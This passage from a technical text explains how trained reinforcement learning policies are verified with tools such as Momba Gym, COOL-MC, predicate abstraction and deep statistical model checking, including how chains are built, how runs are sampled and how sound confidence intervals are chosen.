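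Momba Gym adds two functions to the standard Gym interface. One lists the actions applicable in the current state. A learning program can use this list to exclude all other actions and so never incur the penalty. The other function forks the environment, creating a copy that continues from the current state. This is useful for Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before choosing a move and is the method behind the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. With only reset and step, the program would have to start a new episode and repeat its earlier actions, which might lead to a different state if the model has random outcomes.

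### Choices outside the agent's control

Other automata in the network may also have nondeterministic choices. Momba Gym resolves these uniformly at random and displays a warning. It uses the same rule when it checks the trained agent by simulation.

Momba's *Exploration Engine* includes a short example of this kind of simulation. The initial state has two transitions, and each leads to one of two destinations, each with probability 0.5. The example picks a transition uniformly and then draws a destination, so each combination comes up a quarter of the time. The model specifies the destination probabilities, but the equal weighting of the transitions comes only from the simulation code.

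The difference can be large. Suppose a robot has to leave a building through one of two doors, and a porter locks one of them after the robot has chosen. The porter is a separate automaton with one edge for locking each door, and the model gives no probabilities for these edges. If the robot's policy is to take the left door, it succeeds with probability 0 in the worst case, where the porter always locks the left door, and with probability 1 in the best case, where the porter always locks the right door.

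In Momba Gym, the porter flips a fair coin, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.5. This value is correct for that model, but it does not measure how often a real porter locks the left door, and it is not a lower bound on the robot's probability of success with other porters. The policy violates a requirement that the robot get out with probability at least 0.4 whatever the porter does, even though simulations would show a success rate of about 0.5.

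The coin flips also affect what the agent learns. Suppose the robot can also climb out of a window, which works with probability 0.4 whatever the porter does. During training, the doors give a success rate of 0.5, so the agent learns to use a door. Someone who needs a guarantee should prefer the window, because its worst-case success probability is 0.4, compared with 0 for the doors.

The result can also depend on how the modeller wrote the porter. If the porter's automaton has two edges for locking the left door, one with a key and one with a bolt, a uniform choice among the three edges locks the left door two thirds of the time. The robot that takes this door then succeeds with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2. A model checker would still compute the same range, from 0 in the worst case to 1 in the best.

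These problems don't arise when the controlled automaton makes all the nondeterministic choices in the model. For other models, MoGym's developers note that users could replace the uniform rule with another. They also planned a version in which several agents control different automata, but a second agent trained as the porter would still represent only one way the porter could behave.

### COOL-MC's simulator for PRISM models

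COOL-MC, which Gross and three colleagues presented in 2022, connects OpenAI Gym to the model checker Storm. If the user has only a PRISM model, COOL-MC wraps it as a Gym environment. The wrapper simulates the model directly from its text, without first building the full state space.

The simulator needs only the current value of each variable. It finds the commands whose conditions are true, and the agent chooses one of their actions. The simulator then samples one of the chosen command's updates and applies it. For example, if the agent chooses a0 in state 0 of the four-state model, the simulator sets s to 1 with probability 0.7 or to 2 with probability 0.3, then finds the commands that apply in the new state.

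stormpy's *Working with Simulators*, part of the documentation for Storm's Python interface, also describes a simulator that runs on a complete model in memory. That simulator is fast and convenient, but memory limits the size of the model. One of COOL-MC's test problems has an agent and two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, which gives 100³, or a million, combinations of positions. Its full MDP has 1,077,628 states and about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. A training episode in COOL-MC lasts at most 100 steps by default, so it encounters only a tiny part of this model.

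Like COOL-MC, PRISM can simulate a model without building it, according to PRISM's *Debugging Models With The Simulator*. Momba's exploration engine also computes the transitions of one state at a time. A model far too large for a full analysis can therefore still be used for training with COOL-MC or Momba.

The two tools differ more in how they treat nondeterminism. Momba Gym's agent controls one automaton, while the policy in COOL-MC resolves every choice in the MDP. If the two-door building were written as an ordinary PRISM model, COOL-MC's agent would also make the porter's choices. It could take the left door and have the porter lock the right one, succeeding with probability 1. To get a meaningful result, the modeller would have to specify probabilities for the porter's behaviour. The same robot and porter can give a success probability of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the porter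 is hostile, random or under the agent's control.

COOL-MC normally gives the agent the model's variables as its observation, but users can disable or transform variables. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model based on about 17,000 patient records. The model identifies each state by a number, but the policy receives that state's 47 clinical features. These give the network information about how similar two patients are, which a state number would not.

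Like Momba Gym, COOL-MC can penalise the agent for choosing an unavailable action. *MC PIA*, the documentation for one version of COOL-MC, recommends making all actions available in every state to improve training, but this may change the results of model checking. In the four-state model, for example, a modeller could add an action a1 to state 1 that leaves the process there. The highest probability of reaching the goal would stay at 0.86, but the lowest would fall from 0.32 to 0, because a policy could choose a1 in state 0 and keep choosing it in state 1, never reaching the goal.

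The documentation also recommends attaching rewards to transitions and leaving out loops in terminal states, because the simulator stops there. Gross's four-state example instead attaches a reward of 1 to the goal state and includes a loop there. A model checker that summed this reward over an unlimited run would add 1 at every step after the process reached the goal, giving an infinite total. In training, the episode ends at the goal, so the agent's return would differ from the model checker's total.

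Users can also train an agent in a separate Gym environment and use the PRISM model only for checking, which lets them keep a fast or detailed simulator for training. Gross and colleagues did this with the grid game Frozen Lake, in which the agent moves across slippery ice to reach a frisbee. They trained a neural network in the original Gym version for 100,000 episodes and then checked it on a PRISM model of the game.

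COOL-MC does not require a formal relation between the training environment and the PRISM model. The user has to make sure that their states and actions correspond, and the tool can convert the values of individual variables that do not match. In Frozen Lake, for example, the agent moves in the intended direction a third of the time. If the PRISM model used a probability of one half instead, COOL-MC could still check the policy, but the result would apply to a less slippery lake than the one the agent trained on.

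### Rewards and the probability of success

The reward in Momba Gym comes from the same property that the user wants the agent to satisfy, so its relation to the probability of success is easy to calculate. Suppose a policy reaches the goal with probability p and a bad state with probability f, and never chooses an unavailable action. Without discounting, its expected return under the default rewards is

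100p − 100f.

If every run ends in a goal or bad state, f is 1 − p and the expected return is 200p − 100, so a higher return always means a higher probability of success. In the four-state model, the policy that chooses a0 has a success probability of 0.86 and an expected return of 72. For the policy that chooses a1, the values are 0.32 and −36.

This is no longer true if some runs go on forever. Suppose a bold policy reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and fails with probability 0.4, so its expected return is 20. A cautious policy reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever without failing. Its expected return is 50, so the agent learns to prefer it, although the bold policy is more likely to satisfy the reach-avoid objective. Setting the reward for bad states to 0 corrects this, because the expected return is then 100p for every policy. The sepsis model uses a reward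 of 1 for survival and 0 for death, so its undiscounted expected return is the probability of survival.

Discounting can also change which policy is best. In their 2022 experiments, Gross and colleagues used a discount factor γ of 0.99. This has the same effect on the expected return as a 1% chance, after every step, of the episode ending with no further reward. A long route to the goal becomes less attractive, even if it is safer.

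Suppose a short route takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.80, while a long route takes 51 steps and succeeds with probability 0.95. Both end in a bad state if they fail. Under Momba Gym's default rewards, the expected returns without discounting are 60 for the short route and 90 for the long one. With γ = 0.99, the return of the long route is

0.99⁵⁰ × 90 ≈ 54.5,

while that of the short route is still 60. The agent should therefore learn to take the short route, which is four times as likely to fail. A discount factor closer to 1 would reverse this preference, but it often makes learning slower or less stable. Discounting also reduces the penalty for late failures, so an agent that cannot reach the goal at all can still raise its return by failing later.

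In COOL-MC, the reward comes from the PRISM model or the separate Gym environment, and users state the property separately. This lets them train agents for goals that a reach-avoid objective cannot express, such as lowering costs. But a policy with a high return may do badly on the property. In COOL-MC's smart grid task, for example, the agent controls the production of renewable and non-renewable energy. It receives a penalty at each step for producing more non-renewable than renewable energy, and a penalty of 1,000 for a blackout, which ends the episode. The property Gross and colleagues checked was the probability of a blackout within 1,000 steps.

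With the limits used in training, the penalty can reach 3 per step even without a blackout. Without discounting, a policy that avoids blackouts for 1,000 steps at this rate accumulates a penalty of 3,000 and scores worse than one that causes a blackout immediately. With γ = 0.99, its discounted penalty stays below 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300, and avoiding the blackout becomes the better choice. Discounting therefore brings the reward closer to the property here, whereas it moves the reward further from the property in the example with the two routes.

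## Computing exact probabilities for a trained policy

A high return does not always mean a high probability of meeting a requirement, so anyone who needs this probability has to compute it for the trained policy. COOL-MC does this by building the Markov chain that the policy induces on the PRISM model and then using Storm to check the chain against a PCTL formula.

### Building the induced chain

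COOL-MC does not build the whole MDP and then delete the actions the policy never takes, because the whole MDP may not fit into memory. It explores the model from the initial state and follows only the policy's choices. Gross sets out the procedure in the platelet study:

1. Start in the model's initial state.
2. Skip the state if the chain already contains it or if it is irrelevant to the property.
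3. Otherwise, add the state to the chain and run the policy on it to get an action.
4. Find every state this action can lead to, and copy the transition probabilities from the PRISM model into the chain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of these successors until no new states turn up.
6. Have Storm check the finished chain.

In the four-state model, suppose the policy chooses a0 in state 0 and the property is P≥0.8 [¬empty U goal]. COOL-MC adds state 0 with transitions to state 1 (0.7) and state 2 (0.3), without exploring a1. It then adds state 1 with transitions to state 2 (0.8) and state 3 (0.2). Exploration stops at states 2 and 3 because the outcome is already decided there. Storm computes a success probability of 0.86 and returns true.

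The network's architecture doesn't matter to COOL-MC, which only feeds each reachable state into the network once and reads off the action. More layers make each run slower. The same procedure would also work for a lookup table or a decision tree. Bacci and Parker instead encode the network as an optimisation problem. Gross and colleagues point out that this restricts the architectures Bacci and Parker's tool can handle. COOL-MC has to visit states one at a time, so it needs discrete states and actions.

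The policy must also be memoryless, because COOL-MC runs it only once per state. Suppose a robot turns left the first time it reaches a junction and right every time after that. COOL-MC would record only the left turn, so the chain would describe a robot that always turns left. A modeller could fix this by splitting the junction into two states, one for the first visit and one for later visits. This works if the policy remembers only a few things, but a recurrent network carries a long list of real numbers from one step to the next. Almost every history produces a different list, so the number of states would soon become unmanageable.

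### How much smaller the chain is

Gross and colleagues tested COOL-MC on a laptop with 8 GB of memory in 2022. These are some of their results:

| Model | States in MDP | States in chain | Transitions in MDP | Transitions in chain | Time to build chain | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 152 | 34 | 0.25 s | 0 s |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 4.8 s | 0 s |
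| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | 3.2 million | 1.1 million | 1,997 s | 0.28 s |
| Collision avoidance 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118.6 million | 29.3 million | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision avoidance 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 212.0 million | 52.4 million | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| Collision avoidance 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359.8 million | 89.2 million | 6,619 s | failed |

In the taxi model, the agent has to take two passengers to their destinations without running out of fuel. The trained policy follows only a few routes, so most combinations of position, passenger and fuel level never occur, and the chain has about 3% of the MDP's states.

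The chain for collision avoidance on the 10 × 10 grid still contains all million combinations of positions for the agent and the two obstacles. The obstacles move independently of the agent, so fixing the agent's policy rules out almost no states. The number of transitions falls by a factor of about four because the chain keeps only one of the agent's four actions in each state. On an n × n grid, the chain has n⁶ states, so doubling n multiplies the number of states by 64.

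Gross and colleagues identify building the chain as COOL-MC's bottleneck, and on the 10 × 10 grid it takes 93% of the total time. They give 11 × 11 as the largest grid that fits into memory. On the 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC finished building the chain, but the run failed when Storm tried to check it. A faster way of running the network would therefore shorten the wait but not make larger grids possible on the same laptop.

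The collision results are less informative about the agent. They give the expected number of steps until a collision (471 on the 10 × 10 grid and 546 on the 11 × 11 grid) instead of a probability. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers trained the policy on a much smaller grid where every move succeeds, whereas on the grids in the table the agent stays where it is with probability 0.1. These tests therefore show how large a chain the tool can handle, but not how well an agent trained for a 10 × 10 grid would avoid collisions.

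Frozen Lake is small enough to calculate the best possible policy's chance of success by hand and compare the agent with it. Storm computed a probability of 0.18 that the agent falls into the water. On the game's standard 4 × 4 map, the chance of success from each cell is the average of the chances from the three cells the agent may slide to. Solving these equations for the best choice of actions gives a 14/17 chance of success from the start, or about 0.82. The best possible policy therefore also fails with a probability of about 0.18, so the network's policy performs optimally, at least to two decimal places.

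The platelet model shows that the chain can be small even when the environment is very random. Demand varies every day, but most of the model's 1,684,220 states can be reached only through orders that the trained policy never places. The chain for the probability of running out of stock has 5,209 states, and Storm computed a probability of 2.9% within 200 steps. Storm could also analyse this model's full MDP, where the lowest possible probability is about 3 in 10 billion. This minimum ignores the cost of wasted platelets, so it shows that much safer ordering is possible in the model, but not that the agent made a bad trade-off.

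### Permissive policies and changed sensors

An agent may have to work with less precise information than it had in training. Suppose a developer wants to install the taxi policy in a car whose fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At some junction, the original policy goes north at level 8 and east at levels 9 and 10. COOL-MC can analyse the effect of the new gauge in two ways.

One is to build a permissive policy. At each of the three fuel levels, it allows every action that the original policy would take at any of them, so here it allows both north and east. In general, if q stands for the other variables and K for the group of fuel levels that includes the current level i, the permissive policy is

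τ(q, i) = {π(q, k) : k in K}.

A permissive policy leaves some choices open, so the result is a smaller MDP instead of a Markov chain. Storm computes the lowest and highest probabilities of meeting the requirement. If the policy allows both actions in state 0 of the four-state model, these probabilities are 0.32 and 0.86.

The bounds hold for every policy that stays within the allowed actions, including the original one. They can be wide because the calculation may pick the worst allowed action at every step, as if the gauge could show a different worst-case reading each time. A real gauge that always shows 8 for these three levels would be much more consistent. Gross and colleagues found that the bounds are closer together when the group contains fewer fuel levels.

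The other way is feature remapping, which replaces the value of a variable before the policy receives it. If the gauge shows 8 for all three levels, the remapped policy always goes north at this junction. It chooses a single action in every state, so the model checker returns a single probability. Developers can use the same technique to test whether one policy works in cars with different fuel tanks. A policy trained with a 10-unit tank has never received a fuel level of 15, but a developer can map every level above 10 to 10 and then check the policy in a model of the car with the larger tank.

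Remapping is the better choice if the developer knows exactly how the new sensor will behave, while a permissive policy is useful if they know only which values it may confuse.

### Policies that choose at random

The 2022 version of COOL-MC treated a policy that chooses actions at random as if it always took its most likely action, which can be a poor approximation. If a policy picks a0 in state 0 of the four-state model with probability 0.49 and a1 with probability 0.51, the tool would check a policy that always picks a1 there. It would report a success probability of 0.32, but the true value is about 0.58.

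Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action that the policy takes with a probability above zero. They then combine the two sources of randomness. The probability of moving from s to s′ in the chain is

Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a, and Tr(s, a, s′) is the model's probability that this action leads to s′. For an even mix of a0 and a1 in state 0, the probability of moving to state 1 is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, and the probability of moving directly to the goal is 0.15. The policy therefore succeeds with probability 0.15 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.59.

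Gross and Spieker compared this method with the older approximation and with a check of the entire MDP, which does not use the trained policy at all:

| Property | Most likely action only | All actions with their probabilities | Entire MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: eventually collide | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
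| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

In Crazy Climber, a simplified version of an Atari game, the player climbs a wall and has to dodge falling objects. According to the approximation, the agent never collides with one, but according to the full calculation, it eventually will. Both results can be correct for the policies they describe, because even a tiny risk in each round makes a collision certain if the game never ends. A property with a step limit would have been more useful for judging the agent, since without one, a probability of 1 is the same whether the collision comes after ten steps or ten million.

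The two methods agree on avoidance but seem to be checking very different behaviour. The 625 states match the number of ways to position two obstacles on a 5 × 5 grid (25² = 625), so the agent that takes only its most likely action seems never to leave its starting cell, whereas the agent that chooses at random moves around the whole grid.

In all of these tests, the chain has as many states as the full MDP, so building only the reachable part of the model saves no states. Networks of this kind usually compute their probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a probability above zero, so the trained policy can reach every state that any other policy can. The chains have fewer transitions, but Storm built and checked the entire avoidance MDP in 2 seconds, compared with 1,325 seconds for the chain. Measuring the agent still requires the slower calculation, because the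 value of 1.0 for the entire MDP only means that some policy is certain to collide.

The platelet study also trained its agent with PPO, which produces a randomising policy, but it defines the policy it checks as one that always takes the same action in the same state. Its 2.9% figure may therefore not apply to an agent that still chooses actions at random after training.

### Several agents that take turns

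*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends COOL-MC to games in which several trained agents take turns. The modeller adds a variable to the PRISM model to record whose turn it is. At each state, COOL-MC reads this variable and runs that agent's network. The networks together act like a single policy, so the rest of the procedure does not change.

One of the test problems is a battle between two Pokémon, each controlled by its own neural network. With 5 hit points each and no healing potions left, the first agent wins with probability 0.34 and the second with probability 0.66. Each of these checks took 14 seconds. With 20 hit points and one potion each, COOL-MC took 401 seconds to compute a probability of 0.65 that the first agent uses its potion. The chain had 6,720 states, while the full model had more than 31 million and did not fit into memory.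 For an entire battle, which starts with 100 hit points, COOL-MC had not finished after 24 hours.

In another test, the method handled over 100 agents that each choose between two slot machines, while checking the full model ran out of memory at 24 agents. However, the chain for 100 agents had just 100 states, because the trained agents behave very predictably. In the Pokémon battle with 20 hit points, two agents produced a chain 67 times as large. The number of agents is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a model is to check, although the time per state does rise with it, from about 0.1 seconds for 25 agents to 3 seconds for 100.

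The extension again takes only each agent's most likely action. It does not support properties about rewards, because the combined policy does not record which agent receives which reward. Agents that have left the game still take turns in which they do nothing, and these turns count towards the expected number of steps.

The results also apply only to these agents. The first Pokémon's 34% chance of winning is against the second agent's trained policy, and it would need recomputing if a developer retrained that agent. Finding the first agent's lowest chance of winning against any opponent requires leaving the opponent's choices open, which makes the model larger.

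### Checking groups of states together

COOL-MC has difficulty when a policy can reach too many states to list. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, avoid listing them by analysing groups of states in JANI models. A user supplies predicates, which are statements about the variables that are true or false in each state. States for which the same predicates are true form a group. The program then computes which groups the policy can reach from the starting groups.

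Their paper illustrates the idea with two variables, x and y, which range from 0 to 5, and the predicate x ≥ y, which divides the 36 states into two groups. An action reduces x by 1 and is available when x ≥ y. It can lead to the group with x < y, for instance when x and y are both 1. But if the policy takes this action only when x > y, then x ≥ y still holds afterwards, so the action never leads to the other group.

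To find this out for a neural network, the program must check whether there is any state with x = y in which the network scores this action highest. It passes the question to a constraint solver, with each neuron written as a constraint, so the network's architecture matters a great deal. The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each and a simple activation function (ReLU). Most of COOL-MC's 2022 policies had four layers with 512 neurons.

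If the policy cannot reach any group that contains an unsafe state, it is safe for every starting state. If it can reach such a group, the result is inconclusive, because a path through the groups may enter a group at one state and leave it from another, which no real run could do. Adding predicates splits the groups into smaller ones, which removes some of these false paths but leaves more groups to analyze.

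Vinzent and colleagues compared predicate abstraction with explicit enumeration, which, like COOL-MC, runs the policy on every reachable state. On Racetrack, a game in which a car must not hit a wall, enumeration took less than a second, while predicate abstraction proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state. On versions of three planning problems (stacking blocks, sliding tiles and transporting packages), enumeration exceeded its memory limit of 4 GB. Predicate abstraction proved the policies for stacking blocks safe from all starting states, and the policy for sliding tiles safe from 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states. Grouping states therefore helps when many states are similar, but it can be much slower than running the policy on each state of a small model.

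A proof of safety in this sense does not show that a policy is any good. The method lets a policy choose an unavailable action, which stops the run, so a policy that always does this from safe starting states would count as safe.

Another limitation of the 2022 method is that it only determines whether the policy can ever reach an unsafe state, however unlikely that is. Vinzent and colleagues had to leave out the slippery version of Racetrack because a car will always crash if every attempt to steer or brake fails. For such a model, it is more useful to compute the probability of a crash.

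*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticises the method mainly because users must supply the predicates by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated this step. When their program finds a path to an unsafe group, it checks whether the path is real and, if not, adds predicates that exclude it. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extended the method to probabilities. It can check whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below a given limit, and repeated runs with different limits give lower and upper bounds. In their experiments, it found useful bounds, while encoding the same problems for existing probabilistic model checkers was ineffective. For a policy with few reachable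 states, COOL-MC has the advantage of giving a single number and accepting larger networks.

### The model and the real environment

All these methods prove properties of a policy in a formal model. COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between this model and the agent's training environment, so it computes a probability even if the two differ, as they did in the collision test.

Gross and colleagues reply that users do not need two environments, because the agent can train on the same PRISM model that Storm later checks. If users do have two, remapping and permissive policies can account for differences in what the agent observes.

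Training on the PRISM model means the policy is trained and checked on the same model, but any differences between that model and the real system remain. Remapping and permissive policies address problems such as an imprecise fuel gauge, but not incorrect transition probabilities.

Small errors in these probabilities can matter over a long run. In the platelet model, each day consists of two steps, an order and the random demand, so 200 steps correspond to 100 days. Suppose the model assigns just 0.1% of each day's probability to the wrong levels of demand. The chance that this makes a difference at least once in 100 days is at most

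1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The true probability of running out of stock could therefore be as high as 12.4% instead of 2.9%, though the actual error may be much smaller. Gross notes that the demand figures come from a single regional blood bank in the Netherlands and that the result may not apply elsewhere. A user can test how sensitive the result is to these figures by changing the demand rates in the PRISM model and checking the same policy again. Changing the rates does not help if the model leaves out something important, such as a delayed delivery.

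The property can also differ from what the user wants to know. In the platelet model, "empty" means that the total stock is zero, and the model adds new deliveries in the same step as it subtracts the day's demand. Suppose the blood bank has 5 units in stock, has ordered 3 more, and receives requests for 9. Four requests go unmet, but the next state contains the 3 new units, so it does not count as empty. The 2.9% figure therefore leaves out some shortages that would matter to patients. To include them, the modeller would have to add a label for unmet demand and recheck the policy.

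## Estimating probabilities for a trained policy by simulation

COOL-MC has to store every state the policy can reach, which made the 12 × 12 collision-avoidance grid too large for the researchers' laptop. Statistical model checking avoids storing these states by simulating many runs and reporting the share that meet the requirement, with an error and a confidence level, for instance "0.86, with an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence". *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) introduced DSMC, in which a trained neural network makes the choices that the model leaves open during simulation.

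### Deep statistical model checking on Racetrack

The researchers built DSMC into modes, the statistical model checker in the Modest Toolset, a collection of verification programs. Whenever a run reaches a state with a choice, modes passes the state to the network and takes the action the network returns. It then samples the outcome according to the model's probabilities and continues the run. If the network picks an unavailable action, the run moves to an extra state and stays there, so it counts as not reaching the goal. The researchers chose this over using the network's highest-scoring available action because they wanted such mistakes to lower the estimate.

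The test problem was Racetrack, in which a car must drive across a grid to a finishing line without hitting a wall. At each step, the network can change each of the two components of the car's velocity by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine actions. The road is slippery, so the change fails with probability 0.2. The researchers estimated the probability of crashing from each cell of the track, with the car initially at a standstill, and displayed the results as heat maps. Most of these probabilities were below 0.1 on a small track, but they were above 0.5 over large areas of two other tracks.

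In a stress test, the researchers raised the probability of a failed change from 0.2 to 0.5 without retraining the network. They compared the network's chance of reaching the finish with the highest possible chance, computed with the toolset's exact model checker, mcsta. The network matched the best policy only near the finishing line. Because even the best policy sometimes crashed on this road, the comparison separates the network's mistakes from crashes that no policy could have prevented.

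An estimate applies only to the state in which the runs start. On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the starting line learned to take the lower route and ignored the upper part of the track. The heat map showed this, but runs from the starting line would not have. One odd cell in a heat map is still weak evidence of a problem, because if each cell's interval has 95% confidence, about 30 intervals on a 600-cell track may miss the true value.

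Zarei, Wang and Pajic had a similar idea the same year. In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), they used statistical model checking on learning-based controllers for a car climbing a hill, a two-legged robot and a magnetic levitation system.

### Two ways to connect an agent to modes

The first version of DSMC worked only with specific networks. In 2022, the developers extended the modes tool for MoGym to handle any MDP written in one of the toolset's input languages. They also added two Python functions for checking an agent.

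`check_oracle` accepts any Python function that takes an observation and returns a decision. The function can be a neural network from any library, a lookup table or a hand-written rule, so users can compare a trained agent with a simple one on the same model. Simulation is slower, however, because modes has to call Python for every decision.

The function `check_nn` is faster but accepts only networks from PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. It extracts the network's layers and writes them to a file, which modes loads and evaluates without calling Python. The function is designed for networks that are a plain sequence of layers, so someone whose network has branches would have to use `check_oracle`. Agents written in other programming languages can exchange observations and decisions with modes over a socket connection.

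Both functions have the same options for actions and observations as MoGym's training environment, and users should choose the settings they used in training.

### How many runs are enough

Let p be the unknown probability that a run meets the requirement, and let p̂ be the share of successes in k independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share is off by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²).

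For a confidence of 1 − δ, the right-hand side must be at most δ. Solving for k gives

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The logarithm of 40 is about 3.689, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. The same calculation gives these numbers for other levels of precision:

| Error | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
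| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

The number of runs, k, grows with the square of 1/ε, so each additional decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many runs. Raising the confidence requires relatively few additional runs because k grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every p, but it usually requires more runs than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) instead recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution of the number of successes. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs.

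Users who only want to know whether a policy meets a limit may need far fewer runs. Suppose the requirement is a success probability of at least 0.8, and 738 runs give an estimate of 0.86 with an error of 0.05. The interval from 0.81 to 0.91 lies above the limit, so the policy passes. If the interval contained 0.8, the result would be inconclusive. Some tools, including modes, also offer a sequential test that evaluates the results as they come in and stops once the evidence for one answer is strong enough.

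An estimate can also slightly exceed the best achievable value. MoGym's developers estimated that one of their agents reaches its goal with a probability of 86.57%, although the highest probability any policy can achieve in that model is 86.45%. The difference is well within their permitted error of one percentage point, so the agent could be optimal or about a point worse.

### Memory and time compared with exact checking

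The formula for k does not contain the number of states, so the same guarantee takes 18,445 runs whether the model has four states or four billion. The simulator stores only the current state and a few running totals, so its memory use does not grow with the number of runs.

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues tested this in an extended version of their Racetrack study. They enlarged one track by dividing each cell into up to 25 smaller cells, which increased the model to almost 150 million states. The average number of runs per starting cell hardly changed. Computing time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map, because the car needed more steps to reach the finish.

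The quality of the network had a larger effect on the number of runs. Networks with little training crashed almost every time, and well-trained ones nearly always reached the goal, so in both cases modes needed few runs. Networks in between took the longest. This pattern arises when a tool adapts the number of runs to the results instead of fixing it with Hoeffding's inequality. The usual approximation for 95% confidence is

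k ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / ε².

With an error of 0.01, this gives about 9,600 runs for a success probability of 0.5, but only about 380 for 0.99.

Simulation saves memory because it does not have to store the chain, but whether it also saves time depends on the model. The collision-avoidance policy on the 10 × 10 grid can reach a million states, so COOL-MC has to run the network a million times to build the chain. For a property with a limit of 100 steps, 18,445 simulated runs need up to 1.84 million decisions. On the 12 × 12 grid, the policy can reach almost three million states, while the simulation still needs at most 1.84 million decisions.

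For the blood bank, exact checking takes much less computation than simulation. The chain has 5,209 states, whereas 18,445 runs of 100 days would require 1.84 million orders. With an error of one percentage point, simulation could only place the 2.9% probability of running out of stock within a range such as 1.9% to 3.9%.

However, simulated runs are independent, so they are easy to divide among many processors. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues used 158,377 hours of processing time in total, mostly because they checked many starting cells for many networks.

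Simulation has the clearest advantage when exact checking is infeasible. Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *STMC* that their statistical model checker handled all their large benchmark systems, some with up to 10^14 states. It samples runs more evenly than ordinary random sampling does, which cut the number of runs by a factor of more than three on average when the researchers divided the random draws into many groups. In *Digging for Decision Trees*, Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024) modelled material transport in an open-pit mine and found exact checking infeasible even for small mines, so they used simulation to search for good policies.

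### Confidence intervals that miss too often

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole procedure. The actual percentage is the coverage probability. A statistical method is sound if its coverage is at least the stated level for every possible true value. Many common methods reach that level only on average over all true values, so their coverage can be much lower for a particular agent.

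The textbook method is the normal interval,

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k).

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when the event is rare and there are too few runs to observe it several times. Suppose an agent fails in one of every 1,000 runs on average. In a test of 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The formula then gives an interval from 0 to 0, which does not contain the true value of 0.001. As a result, the interval contains the true value in only about 63% of such tests, instead of 95%.

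The same problem can occur with expected rewards. A reward of 1,000 that occurs with probability 1/1,000 has an expected value of 1. The chance of never receiving it in 500 runs is about 61%, and the normal interval is then again 0 to 0. Budde and colleagues measured coverage of about 39% for a model whose expected value comes from a rare, large reward.

Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough makes it less reliable. A few similar early results can make the interval narrow by chance, so sampling tends to stop when the sample is misleading. The Chow-Robbins method stops this way, and its coverage approaches the stated level as the permitted error approaches zero but may be lower for any actual error. Even a Clopper-Pearson interval, which is sound for a fixed number of runs, becomes unsound if it is checked after every run and sampling stops once it is narrow enough. The number of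 runs has to be set in advance, or the method has to allow for the repeated checks.

Budde and colleagues tested the methods on 44 expected-reward problems from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, with 5,000 repetitions for each. At a 95% confidence level, the normal interval's coverage was significantly too low on 10 problems, with a minimum of 91%. Chow-Robbins fell short on 16 and dropped to 72% on one. The sound methods always met the 95% level. These results suggest that a normal interval with a fixed number of runs is often a reasonable approximation, but that stopping early can be quite misleading.

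Verification tools use unsound methods too. Of the ten tools in Budde and colleagues' survey that can estimate a probability to a given precision, only two used a sound method by default. Earlier versions of the tool modes used an adaptive method that seems to meet its stated confidence level in practice but lacks a complete proof. Newer versions calculate the number of runs in advance from the Clopper-Pearson interval.

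### No failures in 1,000 runs

A test without any failures is good news, but it does not show that the failure probability is zero. To find the upper limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, we look for the failure probability p at which a test without failures would have a chance of just 2.5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.025.

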